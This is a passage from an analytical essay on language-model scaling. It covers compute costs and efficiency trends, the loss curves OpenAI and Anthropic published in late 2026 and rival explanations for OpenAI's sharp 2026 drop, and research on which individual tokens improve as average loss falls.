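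I think "several times a year" is still a fair estimate, because quite different methods all give it. The essay also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a gain of two to five times a year.

The source of the gains is less clear. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two networks are not very different in design. Better data could account for much of this. Developers now filter their text heavily, write synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3 per cent of the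 training compute. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

The other explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, found this for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and estimated that all the changes they studied together make training over 20,000 times as efficient, which is a 2.23-fold gain per year. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from a few old inventions that became more useful as budgets grew, and progress would slow if budgets stopped growing. But this explanation doesn't fit the most recent evidence very well. The Epoch essay notes that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

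The figure of 2.23 is more relevant to the price of a drop in loss than the guess of ten, because Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency by loss. The guess of ten is about capability and includes post-training. Synthetic text aimed at a benchmark can also raise the score without making the model better at predicting ordinary documents.

### Why the next drop still costs more

Let p be the price of one FLOP, a the factor by which better software multiplies compute, and x the reducible loss that a developer wants to reach. Rearranging the scaling law gives

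cost of reaching x = (p/a) × (K/x)^(1/κ)

Lu writes the same relation with energy in place of money. Cheaper chips lower p and better software raises a, so the cost of reaching a given loss falls by the same percentage at every loss level. But the cost rises steeply as x shrinks, because 1/κ is about 5.6, and developers spend their savings on reaching a smaller x.

If software has become 2.23 times as efficient each year for the four years since Chinchilla, it is now about 25 times as efficient. Reaching the loss in the table's second row, 1.880 nats, would then cost $2.7 million instead of $67 million. A developer who still spent $67 million would reach a lower loss, about 0.035 nats above the floor. Raising the budget from $67 million to $670 million would lower the loss by a further 0.012 nats, compared with 0.021 nats with the old software. The average price of 0.01 nats on that step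 would therefore rise from $290 million to about $510 million, even though every level of loss would cost one twenty-fifth as much to reach as before.

The yearly trends show the same pattern. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency grows 2.23-fold, effective compute grows about elevenfold, and each year's drop in loss is about a third smaller than the previous year's. The cost of the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year, so the price of each 0.01-nat reduction in loss at the frontier rises about fivefold a year.

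A developer could also keep its budget constant and rely on efficiency gains to reduce loss. With chips improving by 49 per cent a year and software by a factor of 2.23, the same money would buy 3.3 times as much effective compute each year and remove about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss. Lu's conclusion that scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency follows from this arithmetic, because a constant budget would otherwise produce the same loss every year.

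### Power, chips and construction time

However much a developer spends, it can't get compute faster than companies can build data centres. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest one known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. On the assumptions above, it could complete a 10^28 FLOP run in a little over six months.

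Lowering the loss by another 0.01 nats would take twelve times as much compute, or more than six years on the same site. To finish in nine months, a developer would need about 13 million H100 equivalents, which would draw about 13 gigawatts and cost around $500 billion to build. The table's $77 billion counts only the share of that hardware's life that the extra compute would use. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2, should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

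Epoch AI estimates that nine months is about the longest a training run can last and still make economic sense. Frontier runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 each year and should reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once they reach the limit, developers will need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

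The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs, which has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. A few developers can make up the difference for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half.

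Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips. Output can still rise quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

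Financing was not the immediate limit on AI compute as of August, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors had committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic, and about $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. But lenders wanted protection, and Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that $30 billion pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's support and is repaid last in a default, pays 8.5 per cent.

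## The loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their losses, so outsiders have mostly had to extrapolate from small experiments. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published an essay with OpenAI's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. He wrote that the figures help competitors judge OpenAI's position, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures across the industry justifies publishing them. He also proposed that developers agree on limits to progress based partly on loss. Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve.

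### OpenAI's values

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own software. The table gives the values from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news article about the essay, with each loss converted to a perplexity. Models in the same row share a base model.

| Date | Model | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
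| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
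| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The perplexities assume natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the geometric mean probability given to the correct token rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The losses are less than half those for web text in the earlier scaling-law table, probably because code is full of brackets, indentation and repeated names, which are easy to predict.

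Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks partly because benchmarks stop being useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, models had nearly perfect scores on the tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period, and today's tests are almost useless for measuring those older models. All of these models can still be ranked by their loss on a fixed text.

His main example of the benefit of lower loss is mathematics. OpenAI regularly gives its models unsolved problems, and he writes that groundbreaking results began to appear with a model whose loss was about 0.76. OpenAI's chart labels GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, with the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. On 8 September the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, for the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents had worked on it, running on an internal model much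 stronger than GPT-6 Astra. The solution therefore also took a great deal of inference compute, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of the lower loss.

Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries could begin in pretraining research as early as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of 1.97 to 2.01). Aubard (2026) notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that this range is an extrapolation and that Pachocki does not know which abilities would appear there. He adds that nobody may be testing for them yet. Past experience is little help in guessing them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the chart each ability would fall.

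The internal model's loss would have to fall by 0.032 to enter the range, less than the 0.045 drop between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A 0.032 drop would take two and a half months at the pace METR estimates for 2026, but about a year and a half at the pace of the preceding years.

### The break in early 2026

METR estimated those two rates by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In the fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unreleased internal model. Its date isn't quite comparable with the others, because a released model has usually gone through months of further training and testing after pretraining.

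The ratio of seven is rough. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The later line is fitted to five models. The earlier line depends heavily on GPT-3.5, since loss fell by 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but by only 0.025 in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A straight line through the seven models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 falls by about 0.010 a year, less than half METR's figure.

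The change is large whichever line one prefers. From December 2025 to November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 0.127, five times as much as in the previous 33 months, whereas the earlier sections showed that steady growth in effective compute brings a smaller drop each year. This does not refute the scaling law, which relates loss to compute rather than to dates, but it does mean that either something other than steady growth in effective compute happened at OpenAI or something is wrong with the measurement.

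Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break. METR had expected one because it thought loss probably tracks at least some aspects of intelligence. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example in long reasoning. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and the balance between progress in reasoning and progress in pretraining has changed over time at OpenAI. Capability could therefore have risen steadily, first mainly through reasoning and then with more help from pretraining. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, and their note has had less review than METR's research reports.

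### AI-assisted research

The fall may be faster partly because AI now speeds up the research behind new models. If so, the pace could keep rising, as each better model helps build the next. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and only part to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

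OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents affect the company's own work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's pretraining staff said that people had come up with every idea they considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some answers described ideas worked out in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and some researchers credited Codex with an important insight.

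GPT-6 Astra already had a loss of 0.783, so more than four-fifths of the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra came before Codex contributed any of the main ideas. This counts against the view that AI-generated ideas caused the break. It is weaker evidence against a broader role for AI, because agents can write code, run experiments and find bugs, which lets researchers test their own ideas sooner. The staff were also answering from memory about where ideas came from, which is hard to judge after a long conversation with an assistant.

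### Two years of delayed work

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the break. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, which gw dates to about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of normal progress by human researchers, and then trained several larger models in quick succession. It could do so because its computing capacity had meanwhile grown faster than its pretraining runs, a gap gw calls a compute overhang.

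From the notes on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That would put five or six months between Spud and this later base model, which is plausible because outside estimates of the largest training runs are usually three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

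OpenAI's own values fit this account well. Loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.073 a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These figures suggest a long pause followed by a rapid recovery, not unusually fast progress over the whole period.

GPT-4.5 is further evidence for a backlog. This larger model reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, almost the same as OpenAI's models a year later. The loss of the next base models went back up to about 0.90. The flat part of the curve therefore partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release, and it understates how much OpenAI's ability to train good predictors had improved. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

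If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed research and the spare compute, whereas it should continue or speed up if AI is now driving the research. The internal model's loss is another 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet, but a two-year backlog could easily take more than nine months to work through. Pachocki's footnote suggests that both causes are contributing.

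### More code, another tokenizer or a small test

Some of the fall might come from changes in what OpenAI trains on. A model that has seen more code will usually predict code better, even if it predicts history books or medical notes no better than before. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that could still improve pretraining. The break also coincides with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming.

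In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and used the combinations to train small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han measured these gains with ten fairly easy benchmarks because they thought loss on one fixed text would be misleading when comparing models trained on different data. OpenAI's chart compares models by loss on one fixed text, and the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra must differ a great deal.

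Measuring loss separately on many kinds of text would test whether extra code is the main reason OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since February. If its loss on fiction or law had also fallen much faster, extra code could not be the main reason. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma, which measures loss on 546 domains of English and code, because a low loss on one kind of text does not guarantee a low loss on others.

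Some indirect evidence suggests that the improvement goes beyond familiarity with code. OpenAI reported on 10 November that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That ability would be unlikely to improve if the models had merely learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers. The age of the test code could also matter. If much of it is recent, it will use libraries and conventions that could not have been in GPT-3.5's training data, so newer training text alone would give later models an advantage.

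The change of tokenizer that Mowshowitz mentions is less likely to explain the break, because it came with GPT-4o in May 2024, almost two years earlier. The newer tokenizer, o200k, has a larger vocabulary and tends to split text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Suppose it needs 3 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. GPT-4 Turbo's loss of 0.909 would then correspond to 0.937 with the new tokenizer, and the improvement to GPT-4o would be 0.033 instead of 0.005. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the loss improved somewhat more during the flat years than it appears to have.

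Another change of tokenizer in 2026 could in principle have lowered the loss without improving prediction. The new tokenizer would have had to split the same code into 17 per cent more tokens to take the loss from 0.888 to 0.761, which would have made every answer about code slower and more expensive. It would also have lowered the loss only once, whereas OpenAI's loss fell with each of five successive base models.

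Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. With a small test, a few unusual files can shift the average. But every model is tested on the same files, so much of this error cancels out when one model's loss is subtracted from another's, and chance alone is unlikely to produce five falls in a row. A more serious risk is that researchers who use the same test regularly choose data and methods partly by their results on it. Their models could then gradually become fitted to the test without being trained on it. Measuring loss on a fresh sample of code would show whether this had happened.

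### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's internal measure of capability.

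The heights of the two companies' curves cannot be compared. Each company tests on its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and one codebase may be more predictable than another. The companies may also use different tokenizers. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each measures loss in its own units. If one chart ended at 0.6 and the other at 0.7, nobody could tell which company had the better predictor. To find out, both would have to run their models on the same text and report bits per byte.

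oaoage writes that the slopes can still be compared, but even this needs some care. Imagine that OpenAI added enough boilerplate to its test to double the number of tokens, and that every model predicted the boilerplate perfectly. Every loss on the chart would halve, and so would both of METR's slopes. The break would still be in February 2026, and the later slope would still be 7.1 times the earlier one. The date of a bend and the change in slope are therefore safer to compare than the number of nats lost per year.

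METR compared the two companies in an update to its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports gw's view that much of OpenAI's sharp acceleration is a recovery from its own slow years. Help from AI is one possible explanation for any smaller acceleration at Anthropic, since both companies use their models for research.

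Kaplan is more concerned with how much the curve misses than with its bend. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that models with nearly equal losses can differ widely in ability. He reports that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal but hardly changed the loss.

### The missing compute

Neither company published the training compute behind each point, so the curves can't show whether a drop in loss has become cheaper.

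The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much effective compute the drops would require. To go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂ with a floor of E, effective compute has to grow by a factor of

((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/κ)

The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table uses three guesses for it. The exponent κ, 0.178, comes from the corrected Chinchilla fit, although that fit is for a different kind of text.

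| Assumed floor (nats) | GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 (33 months) | GPT-5.2 to the internal model (11 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 18 times |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 80 times |

On the trends described earlier, effective compute at the frontier grows about elevenfold a year, or ninefold in 11 months. If the floor is 0.3, OpenAI's progress in 2026 was slightly below that normal pace. If the floor is 0.5, progress was about twice the normal pace, which a backlog could easily explain, and if it is 0.6, progress was far above the normal pace.

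The earlier period looks abnormal with any of the three floors. Effective compute should have grown several hundredfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the losses imply that it less than doubled. Correcting for a tokenizer that uses 3 per cent fewer tokens would raise the largest estimate only to a factor of 2.6. The long pause therefore needs explaining more than the fast fall does, which again favours gw's account.

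Anthropic has released a little more about compute. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits the statement to the company's chief science officer.) At the price from the previous section, the computing for such a run costs at most $67 million. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these models used at most five times as much. If the corrected Chinchilla exponent applies, five times the compute removes only about a quarter of the reducible loss, and any further improvement must come from better methods and data.

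An upper limit on the training compute of most models is far less useful than a figure for each one. Two Claude models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP would both be under the limit, although the extra compute alone would make the second model's reducible loss 23 per cent lower than the first's.

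## Which tokens improve when average loss falls

Each point on OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves is an average over many tokens, and the same fall in that average can come from very different changes to individual tokens. Suppose a new model's average loss is 0.01 nats lower than the old one's. If the whole improvement comes from one token in 500, the loss on each of those tokens falls by 5 nats, and the token's probability rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The table compares that case with three other ways of lowering the average by 0.01 nats, using invented starting probabilities.

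| Tokens that improve | Gain per token (nats) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 500, each a hard step in a solution | 5 | 0.5% | 74% |
| All of them equally | 0.01 | 50% | 50.5% |
| One in 20, all names | 0.2 | 10% | 12% |
| One in 5, all boilerplate | 0.05 | 95% | 99.9% |

If a 500-token solution depends on one hard step, the improvement in the first row raises a model's success rate from near zero to about three in four. The other three improvements barely change that rate. Yet all four make a typical 500-token passage 148 times as likely to come out word for word, because loss counts every token of the original wording, even though most tasks would accept many other wordings.

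The average loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 0.127 nats per token between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A fall of that size could come from a 5-nat improvement on one token in 39 with no change on the rest, but OpenAI has not published how the fall was distributed across tokens.

### The argument about the last bits

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, makes a well-known case that late improvements are valuable. The essay follows a model's loss, in bits per character, as it learns English. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. The loss falls to about 5 bits when the model learns how common each letter is, to 3 or 4 when it learns words and punctuation, and to just under 3 when it learns which words go together. At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense.

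After that, the remaining mistakes are obvious to a reader but barely affect the average loss. In Branwen's example, a 73-character sentence says that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that word, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence. Forgetting that someone in a story has died adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

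Branwen estimates human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that the gap between models and people contains everything that models still fail to understand. He therefore considers "the final few bits" to be "the most valuable bits". He compares them to rare decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone handles everyday actions equally well, but one bad choice among millions can send someone to prison.

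The figure of 0.7 now looks like a poor threshold. Kimi K2's base model reached 0.638 bits per byte, though on different text, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. A model could match the human average without matching human understanding, because it has memorized far more names, dates and stock phrases than any person, and this can make up for failures of reasoning elsewhere.

The main objection to Branwen is that much of the remaining loss is noise or trivia. Noise can keep the loss high, but no model can learn to predict it, so it can't explain why loss falls on new text. The objection is stronger for trivia, because a model can lower its loss by learning the names of small-town mayors or the licence notice that a company puts at the top of every file. Branwen raised a similar doubt, that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, but thought GPT-3 had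 largely answered it.

### Following individual tokens

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked how well OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, predicted individual tokens during training. Predictions of some tokens, mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, soon stopped improving. Tokens that levelled off early in the model with 1.3 billion parameters also levelled off in the larger models. Predictions of other tokens got worse in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but in larger models they got worse at first and then improved.

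Models with the same overall perplexity made similar predictions on individual tokens, regardless of size. The order in which predictions of different tokens improve therefore seems fairly fixed, at least among models that share training data, as these did. About 40 per cent of tokens fitted none of the patterns that Xia and colleagues defined.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They then sorted some 320,000 test tokens by what had happened to their loss:

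- 51 per cent had a low loss throughout.
- 26 per cent improved markedly.
- 12 per cent got worse.
- 11 per cent had a high loss throughout, probably because they were inherently hard to predict.

The team used this unevenness to train a better model. They trained a reference model on high-quality mathematical text, then scored each training token by how far the main model's loss exceeded the reference model's. Training on only the highest-scoring 60 per cent of tokens raised average accuracy on nine sets of mathematics questions from 21.6 per cent, the result of ordinary training, to 38.1 per cent.

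Reducing loss by one nat evidently improves capability more on some tokens than on others. But much of the benefit came from the reference model, whose training text included mathematics written by GPT models. When the team trained the reference model on the same web text as the main model, the gain shrank from 16.5 points to about 3.

*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a much larger test, of 4 billion tokens. It compared two models that differed in the size of their random starting parameters. The model with the lower average loss did much better on a minority of tokens and about the same or slightly worse on most. The gains came largely from predictions that depend on earlier context. This is some evidence that lower loss does not mainly reflect more memorised facts, although the study compared two ways of starting training rather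 than a small model with a large one.

### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

If individual tokens improve so unevenly, it needs explaining why the average follows a smooth power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a model learns many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a fact, and learns the most frequently used ones first. They assume that the share of tokens that need the kth most common skill is proportional to

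1/k^(α+1)

Learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that need it by a fixed amount. After a model has learned n skills, the remaining reducible loss comes from the skills it hasn't learned and is proportional to 1/n^α, a power law. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills and each affects so few tokens.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial test with 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a power law. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also traces scaling laws to increasingly rare features of natural data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* adds that repeating the same text does not teach a model new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text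 it has.

The skill model makes Lambert's argument about the last few tokens more precise. In this model, a late reduction in loss brings more new skills than an early one of the same size. If α is 0.35, the exponent for model size in the corrected Chinchilla fit, the 10,000th skill comes up 1/22 as often as the 1,000th, so the same fall in loss requires 22 times as many new skills at that point.

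The extra skills also offset part of the rise in compute. Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters. Ten times the compute goes into a model about three times as large, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about three times as many new skills as the previous one. The compute needed per new skill therefore rises about threefold with each step, whereas the compute needed to lower loss by 0.01 nats rises fifteenfold.

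But the later skills are also rarer. If users needed skills as often as they come up in the training text, each new skill would be less valuable in proportion to its rarity, and counting skills would add no information beyond the loss. Lambert's argument works only if some skills are rare in text but important in the problems people want solved. The skill model gives no reason to expect this, since under it a language model would learn a rare fact and an equally rare proof step at about the same time.

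### Whether tokens really improve in steps

Michaud and colleagues also examined real language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters and recorded their loss on about 10 million tokens. Most tokens had a loss near zero, and the average came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, or 3.5 to 6.9 nats. The hard step in the first table starts within this range, at 5.3 nats, so there are enough badly predicted tokens for such improvements, though many of them may be unpredictable names.

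Most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than all at once. Michaud and colleagues suggested that predicting such tokens requires several skills, but conceded that learning might simply be gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) modifies the theory so that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The original theory also predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is 0.26 for the corrected Chinchilla fit, but the fitted value is 0.37.

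In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present better evidence for steps. They did more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. A typical token's loss stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short stretch of training and then levelled off. The same token's loss dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starting points, so the steps are unlikely to be noise, a possibility that Michaud and colleagues could not rule out.

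The drops also had similar shapes, so tokens differed mainly in when their loss dropped. Many drops came early, and progressively fewer came later. These times and one average shape were enough to closely reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell. The same method worked when the amount of data or the size of the model varied instead of the length of training.

The team then gave more weight to documents with many tokens that were due to improve in the next stretch of training, and the loss fell 11 per cent faster. Fitting a single S-curve to every token biases the analysis towards finding a single step, but these results still make evenly spread improvement the least likely of the four cases in the first table.

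### The tokens that steer an answer

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, looked for important tokens in a model's reasoning. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy is the expected loss on the next token if the model's probabilities are right. It was below 0.01 nats for about half the tokens and above 0.672 nats for a fifth.

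The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can go in several directions, while the low-entropy tokens tended to finish a word or a formula. In reinforcement learning, updating a 32-billion-parameter model on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy raised its score on the 2025 competition by 11 points more than updating it on all tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these two methods did about equally well, and training on only the other four-fifths did much worse.

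These results show that a minority of tokens matters most in reinforcement learning, but high entropy is a poor sign of a mistake. Sampling more randomly at high-entropy tokens improved the model's answers up to a point, and sampling less randomly harmed them. Such a token may have several good continuations, in which case some of the loss there is irreducible and harmless.

A more direct test is to change one token and see what follows. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each token in the large model's answers, they checked whether the small model would have chosen the same token. If not, they had the large model finish the sentence from each of the two tokens, and used a third model to judge whether the difference changed the meaning or the reasoning.

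| Type of question | Tokens where the two models differed | Tokens where the difference mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

Fu and colleagues then trained a small program to predict which tokens to hand to the large model. Handing over 12.9 per cent of tokens made the combination 4.6 times as accurate as the small model alone. This result comes closest to directly confirming Lambert's idea, since most of the advantage of a much stronger model came from a small share of tokens. Neighbouring generations of a frontier model are more alike than these two models, so they would probably differ at fewer decisive tokens. A changed sentence also does not always lead to a wrong final answer, because a model can correct the mistake later.

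Their data allow a rough estimate between the extremes of the first table. The small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high at decisive tokens as elsewhere, so these 4.9 per cent of tokens accounted for about 16 per cent of its total entropy. If they also accounted for 16 per cent of a 0.01-nat fall in average loss, spreading that gain evenly among them would raise the probability of each correct token by only about 3 per cent. If the gain were instead concentrated in 5-nat improvements on a few decisive tokens, it would fix about one in 3,000 of all tokens, or three in a 10,000-token solution. Fixing three tokens could still determine whether the model solves a hard problem. The next section considers how such errors accumulate.

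### Common words and kinds of text

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most common words account for nearly three-quarters of the total loss. When they enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 entries, a small model's average loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but its loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. Making the model larger also reduced loss mainly on common words.

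The average improved while predictions of rare words got worse, but this doesn't necessarily support the sceptics. Common words include pronouns such as "he" and "she", like the one in Branwen's example, and many of the words at which reasoning changes direction, such as "not" and "since". If larger models gain mostly on common words, rare names can't be the main source of the improvement. Some of the gain could still come from ordinary phrasing, and word frequency doesn't show how much understanding a prediction took.

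Which kinds of text improve most also depends on the training text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models on three collections of text, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They compared two kinds of test text by fitting a power law in compute to the ratio of their losses. For models trained on one collection, the loss on science and technology questions from MMLU fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute grew, while the loss on humanities questions started higher and fell about 1.7 times as much, from 3.16 to about 1.61.

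With more compute, the gap in loss relative to American English narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. Loss fell faster for countries with more English speakers online, which suggests that a developer's choice of training text partly determines which users benefit. These models used at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the first row of the earlier scaling-law table, so the gaps could be quite different for frontier models.

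### Measurements that would settle the question

OpenAI and Anthropic could test the competing explanations by comparing the loss of successive models token by token. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that these losses can be recorded simply by skipping the averaging step. They also found that a network given token-level probabilities predicted later benchmark scores better than a similar network given only averages.

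The developer would then need to label the tokens that improved. Fu and colleagues' method could identify the decisive ones by continuing from each model's preferred token and checking whether the answer changed. As loss falls, decisive tokens should account for a growing share of each reduction if Branwen is right, and a flat or shrinking share if late reductions come mostly from trivia.

Another test would put the relevant names and facts before each passage. An advantage from storing more facts would then largely disappear, because the older model could use the ones provided, but an advantage in reasoning would remain.

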